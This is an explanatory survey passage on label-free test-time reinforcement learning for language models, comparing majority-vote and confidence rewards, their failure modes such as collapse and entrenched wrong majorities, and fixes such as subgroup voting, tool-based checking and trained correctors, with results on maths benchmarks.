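The usual method for the last step is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question with 32 solutions, of which 18 share a wrong answer, 10 have the right answer and 4 have other wrong answers. With a reward of 1 for the majority answer and 0 for any other, the average is 0.56 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Each solution with the majority answer then gets a signal of +0.88, and every other solution, including the 10 correct ones, gets −1.13. If all 32 solutions agree, every reward equals the average and the question has no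 effect on training.

We can compare this with entropy minimization on a question that has two possible answers. Let $p$ be the probability of the leading answer, $z$ its log-odds, and $s = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ the standard deviation of the rewards when the leading answer wins the vote. Solutions with the leading answer get a signal of $(1-p)/s$ and the others get $-p/s$. Their log-probabilities change with $z$ at the rates $1-p$ and $-p$, so the average push on $z$ is

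$$p\cdot\frac{(1-p)^2}{s} + (1-p)\cdot\frac{p^2}{s} = \frac{p(1-p)}{s} = s .$$

| Probability of leading answer | Push from entropy | Push from agreement reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.097 | 0.49 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 | 0.10 |

Like a hard pseudo-label, the agreement reward pushes hardest when the model is least decided, which is also when the majority vote is most random. If the model gives its leading answer 51% of the time, that answer wins a vote among 33 solutions only about 55% of the time, so successive training steps often push in opposite directions. A confidence threshold, as used in image classification, would exclude such a question, but plain majority voting gives it full weight.

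### Gains, and a rival explanation

Training with the agreement reward can produce very large gains. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after this training, using Zuo and colleagues' published results where they exist. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 hard problems from an American school competition, AMC comes from an easier competition in the same series, and MATH-500 has 500 competition problems at five difficulty levels.

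| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.0% → 36.4% | 12.5% → 71.7% | 50.4% → 88.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Instruct, 3 billion | 6.0% → 13.3% | 19.4% → 31.3% | 43.9% → 61.6% |

However, much of this gain may come from removing obstacles that have little to do with mathematics. For the smallest of these models, the accuracy on each level of MATH-500 was:

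| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 25.9% | 33.0% | 36.3% | 32.5% | 22.3% |
| After | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |

Before training, the model did about as badly on the easiest problems as on the hardest, so something other than difficulty was limiting its accuracy. It may have failed to finish its solutions or to state a final answer in the expected form. After training, it did worse on harder problems, as one would expect.

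Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, started from a version of Qwen2.5-Math already trained to follow instructions. It solved 73.2% of MATH-500 without adaptation and 77.9% with the agreement reward. The test settings differ slightly, but ordinary instruction training also seems to provide most of the 40-point gain that the first table shows on this benchmark.

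*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning can raise scores even with spurious rewards. If so, a higher score doesn't prove that the majority vote gave the model information about the right answers. Two other results fit this reading. When Liao and colleagues trained the smallest model on only the 30 AIME problems, its accuracy rose to 42.9% on AMC and 65.5% on MATH-500, most of the gain it got from training directly on the AMC and MATH-500 problems. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that only 25.4% of the pseudo-labels for the same model were correct, although the agreement reward raised its accuracy on all four of the paper's benchmarks.

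But the correctness of the rewards does matter. Shen and colleagues also trained copies of the same models on true answers to the same questions. On 370 questions from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math did nearly as well with the agreement reward (69.6%) as with true answers (70.9%). On 40 AMC questions, a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 55.4% over three runs with the agreement reward and 64.7% with true answers. The AMC gap somewhat overstates the effect of wrong rewards, because the model trained on true answers had been trained on the answers to the test questions.

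### Rewarding confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it gives every possible token a probability. A confidence reward is high when the probability is concentrated on a few tokens. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues based their reward on entropy in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), and Zhao, Kang and colleagues used a related measure, self-certainty, in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025). Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues made a similar case for minimizing entropy in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (2025).

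A confidence reward doesn't depend on answers agreeing, so in principle it also works for essays or advice, where two answers seldom match exactly. But it is less closely tied to the final answer. A fluent solution with an early mistake can score higher than a hesitant correct one, even if no other solution reaches the same wrong answer.

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, the self-certainty reward raised average accuracy over four maths benchmarks for all three models on which it ran, but by less than the agreement reward:

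| Model | Before | Self-certainty reward | Agreement reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 17.5% | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 33.9% | 37.1% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 47.6% | 52.1% | 58.2% |

Results for the entropy reward in Wang and colleagues' 2026 tests were much worse. They trained five models on each of six benchmarks, four in maths and two that also require specialist knowledge. They measured accuracy at the end of training instead of at its best point, because in practice nobody would know when a decline had begun. Entropy minimization in vision models has the same problem. Compared with the unadapted models, the 30 runs of each method turned out as follows:

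| Reward | Better | Worse | Collapsed before the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| Agreement | 23 | 4 | 3 |

These were comparison runs for a paper that proposes a different method. The entropy reward also used 8 solutions per question, while the agreement reward chose its 8 training examples from 32. The entropy reward's original developers might have got better results with it. Still, it made a model with 7 billion parameters collapse even though the model started well, scoring 72.4% on a set of multiple-choice maths questions.

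A model can earn the full agreement reward on every question by always giving the same answer. Image classifiers collapse in the same way, and nothing in the reward discourages it. On the same multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 39.5% to 10.9% under the agreement reward. The questions have up to ten options, so this is about what a model would score by choosing the same letter every time, although accuracy alone can't confirm that it did. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, mentioned in the section on self-training, reports a similar drift toward agreement on wrong answers. He, Zuo and colleagues document further failures and collapses in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026).

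### Wrong majorities and sampling noise

A majority vote can be wrong for two reasons. The model may give a wrong answer more often than the right one, or the right answer may be ahead but lose by chance in a small sample. Wang and colleagues separate these errors for questions with two possible answers. Let $\rho$ be the probability that one solution is right, and let the model write an odd number $m$ of independent solutions. Let $B$ be 1 if the model's more probable answer is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $V$ be the chance that the vote picks the less probable answer. The chance of a wrong pseudo-label is then

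$$U = (1-B)\,V + B\,(1-V), \qquad\text{with}\qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho - 1/2)^2}.$$

If the right answer is ahead, the vote fails only through bad luck, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as $m$ grows. If the wrong answer is ahead, the vote is right only through luck, and more solutions remove that luck. The binomial distribution gives the exact chance of a wrong pseudo-label:

| Chance that one solution is right | 1 solution | 33 solutions | 129 solutions |
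|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 12% | 1% |
| 55% | 45% | 28% | 13% |
| 45% | 55% | 72% | 87% |
| 40% | 60% | 88% | 99% |

The exponential bound is loose: for a model that is right 60% of the time, it limits the failure rate only to 52% with 33 solutions and 8% with 129. But it establishes the pattern for any number of solutions. As the number of solutions grows, the vote's average error across questions approaches the share of questions the model usually gets wrong. In Wang and colleagues' bound on the trained model's error, that share remains as a fixed term however many solutions or questions are available.

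The votes don't help identify these questions, because a model that is right 40% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time both produce a 60–40 split. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that a wrong majority generally can't be identified without outside information, and their method addresses only the sampling noise. When they tested 16, 32 and 64 solutions per question, more solutions made both the pseudo-labels and the gains more stable.

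Voting can be safer on maths problems than the two-answer case suggests, because most have many possible answers. If a model is right 40% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over six wrong answers, the right answer wins nearly every vote among 33 samples. If its errors all give the same wrong answer, the right one loses about 88% of those votes, as in the table. Self-training's ability to correct the mislabelled cats also depended on whether the errors were scattered or clustered.

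### How wrong answers take over

The analysis above holds for one fixed model, but each training step changes the model whose answers are counted in the next vote. If a wrong answer wins, training makes it more probable, so the next vote is more likely to pick it again.

Liao and colleagues found that the share of wrong majority answers rises sharply with difficulty, from MATH-500 to AMC to AIME. The agreement reward therefore relies on the least reliable pseudo-labels for the problems where a model most needs help. Gains were also smaller on harder problems. The smallest model gained 69 points on the easiest MATH-500 problems and 25 on the hardest.

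Shen and colleagues checked individual rewards against the true answers. In a run with Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, 94.67% of the rewards were right at the start and 94.21% at the end, so training did not make them more reliable. Most of the errors were rewards for wrong solutions, which made up 82% of errors in the last stretch of training.

Overall reward accuracy makes majority voting look better than it is, because most wrong solutions get no reward even when the pseudo-label is wrong. If 8 of 32 solutions share a wrong answer and the other 24 are wrong in different ways, 75% of the rewards are correct, but all the encouragement goes to a wrong answer. It is more revealing to ask how many of the rewarded solutions were right. Shen and colleagues' counts for a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, added up over whole training runs, give:

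| Questions | Rewards that were right | Rewarded solutions that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.7% | 28.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 61.5% | 48.1% |

On the AMC questions, almost half of the reward for agreement went to wrong solutions. After training, the model got half of those questions wrong in all 32 new attempts. When the same model was trained on the true answers instead, this happened on only 5% of the questions. This is partly because that model had learned from the answers themselves, but the rest of the difference suggests that the agreement reward made the model lose correct answers it could have kept.

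Wang and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model becoming more certain while staying wrong. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its accuracy started below 1%. Its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong throughout, but the share of solutions that agreed with the majority climbed steadily and approached 100% while accuracy fell to zero. Arazo and colleagues had to infer growing certainty from an average over wrong predictions, whereas this run shows certainty, pseudo-labels and accuracy together. Because the model had very little accuracy to lose, the run shows how entrenchment proceeds but not how much it damages a capable model.

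Once all solutions to a question agree, the agreement reward gives no signal to disagree, so only training on other questions can change the answer. Collapsed vision networks get stuck in the same way because their gradients fall almost to zero.

### When does confidence track correctness?

A model's entropy can fall because it has become more certain of a wrong answer. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and two wrong ones 0.3 each. After another paragraph of reasoning, it gives the right answer 0.1 and one of the wrong ones 0.9, and its entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.33 nats.

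Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, tested how often entropy and correctness move together in sixteen open models. At several points in each model's written reasoning about a question, they sampled continuations to estimate the probability of each final answer. From these estimates they computed the entropy of the answers and the surprisal of the right one, which is minus the logarithm of its probability, and measured the correlation between the two along the text. A correlation near 1 means that the right answer becomes more probable as the model becomes more certain, and a negative correlation means that it becomes less probable.

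The results depended on how the developers had trained the model. These are some of the averages for GSM8K, the school maths problems from the previous section, and for the algebra problems in MATH, which are harder:

| Model | Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Predicting text only | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| | Also following instructions | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | Predicting text only | −0.30 | −0.62 |
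| | Also following instructions | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Predicting text only | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| | Also following instructions | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | Also reinforcement learning for reasoning | 0.80 | −0.77 |

Of the seven models trained only to predict text, five had a correlation at or below zero on GSM8K and six had a negative one on MATH. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues argue that predicting text teaches a model which words tend to follow others, and connects reasoning to right answers only if the training text does. Instruction training uses worked solutions that end in the right answer, and this training raised the correlation in a controlled test. They attribute the negative values on MATH to problems that are too hard for the models. This fits the smaller models but is less convincing for the DeepSeek model, which was built for problems of this kind.

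Confidence therefore seems to be a useful guide mostly where training on correct answers has made it one, and mostly on problems within the model's reach. But it is uncertain how this correlation relates to the success of a confidence reward. Qwen2.5-Math had a correlation of −0.54 on MATH, yet the self-certainty reward doubled the model's accuracy on MATH-500 in *Beyond Majority Voting*, from 32.2% to 64.3%. The two measures differ, since the correlation follows one solution as it unfolds and the reward compares the token probabilities of several solutions. The reward may also have improved something other than reasoning, which is the rival explanation. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did not train any model with entropy as a reward, and they leave open whether changing a model's entropy would improve its reasoning.

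### Weighting by vote share

Wang and colleagues' own method makes smaller updates on questions where the vote is close. It trains on pairs, each made of a solution with the chosen answer and a solution with another answer. Every pair has a score $\nu$ between 0 and 1, which rises as training makes the chosen solution more probable relative to the other. If $\kappa$ is the share of solutions with the majority answer, the weight of a pair within its question is proportional to

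$$\nu^{1/(2\kappa)} .$$

Suppose a question has two pairs with scores of 0.5 and 0.8. Their weights are 44% and 56% when the vote share is 0.9, and 28% and 72% when it is 0.25. The lower share shifts weight to the 0.8 pair, which needs less correction because training has already dealt with it. This lowers the upper limit on the size of the update by about 14%.

At the start of each training round, however, the model is identical to the version it is compared with, so all the scores are 0.5 and the weights are equal whatever the vote share. The weighting starts to matter only as the model changes within the round. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, replacing the exponent based on the vote share with a fixed one lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on 83 AMC problems and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500.

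The full method matched or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 settings, including two in which every method collapsed. It did better than the unadapted model in 27 settings, compared with 23 for the plain agreement reward. It needs no labels or outside tools, but it can't detect when the majority is wrong, so it treats a question as reliable even if 95% of the solutions share the same wrong answer.

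The same objection applies to another part of the method, a cache of solutions to questions on which the model's sampled answers once all agreed. If a later vote differs from the cached answer, the model trains on the old solutions instead. The cache raised one model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it preserves wrong answers as firmly as correct ones.

### Finer-grained voting

*Beyond Majority Voting* attributes the weakness of the agreement reward to confirmation bias, citing Arazo and colleagues, and proposes SCOPE, which changes the vote in two ways. First, each solution's vote is weighted by the model's confidence, averaged within each reasoning step and then across steps, so two confident votes can outweigh three less confident ones. Second, SCOPE divides the solutions into subgroups and gives each its own pseudo-label, chosen by a vote over a fresh random sample of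 all the solutions. When the vote is close, different subgroups may reward different answers, which preserves the alternatives. SCOPE sets the subgroup size during training by balancing agreement against variety.

| Model | Agreement reward | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion | 37.0% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 41.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 26.4% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 58.2% | 62.2% |

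These are averages over four maths benchmarks. SCOPE needs no labels and takes about 10% more computing time. In the test where 25.4% of ordinary pseudo-labels were correct, SCOPE raised the share to 30.7%, so more than two thirds were still wrong.

Most of the gain comes from subgroups rather than confidence weighting. For Qwen2.5-Math on AIME 2024, accuracy was 16.5% with the agreement reward, 16.7% with confidence weighting but no subgroups, 20.4% with subgroups but no confidence weighting, and 22.5% with both. These differences are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems, but confidence weighting alone also changed the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on both AIME sets. This makes sense if, as Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues found, confidence often fails to track correctness on hard problems, since it then can't distinguish a right minority from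 a wrong majority.

### Checking answers with tools

A wrong majority can lose if some evidence comes from outside the model. In Liao and colleagues' method, a second language model reads each solution and writes a short Python program to recompute the answer. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution's vote counts five times. In the earlier example with 18 wrong and 10 right solutions, suppose 6 of the right ones and 1 of the wrong ones pass this check. The right answer then has 4 + 6 × 5 = 34 votes and the wrong one has 17 + 5 = 22, so the right answer becomes the pseudo-label.

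The method beat the plain agreement reward in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks. Average gains per model were 1.5 to 2.9 points, but many of the individual differences are within the variation between runs. Checking changed the majority answer on 5% of the AIME problems, 11% of the AMC problems and 13% of the MATH-500 problems. The method uses more computation per solution but needs fewer solutions. With 16 solutions per question, it reached 20.0% on AIME 2024 and used 60% fewer tokens than the agreement reward, which reached 15.8% with 64 solutions.

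The method's gains depend on how accurate the checks are. In one test, the checking model's verdicts were right only 73.2% of the time, so Liao and colleagues give confirmed solutions extra votes instead of discarding the rest, because discarding them was less reliable. With a checking model of 0.5 billion parameters, average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for the plain agreement reward. This model often wrote a program that printed the answer it had been asked to check instead of recomputing it. The program then confirmed any answer, so wrong majority answers stayed in place.

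The largest gain was on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. An exact solver can check answers to these puzzles. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% with the agreement reward and 78.5% with the solver's help. The approach needs tasks in which a computer can test an answer, so it does not help with questions such as whether a piece of advice is wise.

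### A corrector trained on a few labels

Shen and colleagues use a small labelled set to train a second model, the corrector, to recognize when the majority answer is wrong. The main model writes many solutions to each labelled question, and the corrector learns to score each one from 0 to 9 for correctness. In one labelled set, 1,621 solutions were right and in the majority, 1,434 were wrong and in the minority, 440 were wrong and in the majority, and 153 were right and in the minority. Training gives extra weight to the last two groups, in which agreement is misleading.

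During training on the unlabelled questions, the corrector stays fixed. It scores a solution that gives the most frequent answer and accepts that answer if the score is at least 5. Otherwise it checks the second most frequent answer, and if it rejects that too, the question gets no reward. In one test, the corrector accepted 52.1% of wrong answers before its own training and 18.4% afterwards.

For the Llama model in the reward counts above, the share of rewarded solutions that were wrong fell from 28.6% to 2.8% on MATH-500 and from 48.1% to 6.7% on AMC. The corrector for AMC trained on 100 labelled MATH-500 questions and none from AMC. However, it left 16% of correct AMC solutions unrewarded, compared with 1% under majority voting.

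A corrector with 4 billion parameters closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the agreement reward and true answers for Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500, and half of it for the smaller Qwen3 model on AMC. On AIME 2024, it raised the smaller Qwen3 model's accuracy from 20.2% to 24.8%, level with the 24.7% the model reached when trained on true answers. With the same computing time, the agreement reward alone did not close the difference in any of five comparisons.

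Part of the benefit comes from having a more capable judge. On AMC, the 4-billion-parameter corrector beat the agreement reward by 3.3 points in the main run, while a 1.7-billion-parameter corrector, the same size as the model in training, beat it by 1.0. Without the labelled examples, the smaller corrector did worse than majority voting on AIME 2024 (19.0% against 20.2%). Shen and colleagues also criticize recent methods that train a checking model on the majority's answers, because a wrong majority can mislead the checker too.

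The labelled sets were small, with as few as 20 questions for AMC and 30 for AIME, but they came from competitions very similar to the target. All the tests were in mathematics, where every label is clear. Correction also fails on some questions. If the corrector keeps rejecting the leading answers without finding the right one, the model gets no reward on that question and can keep giving its wrong answer.
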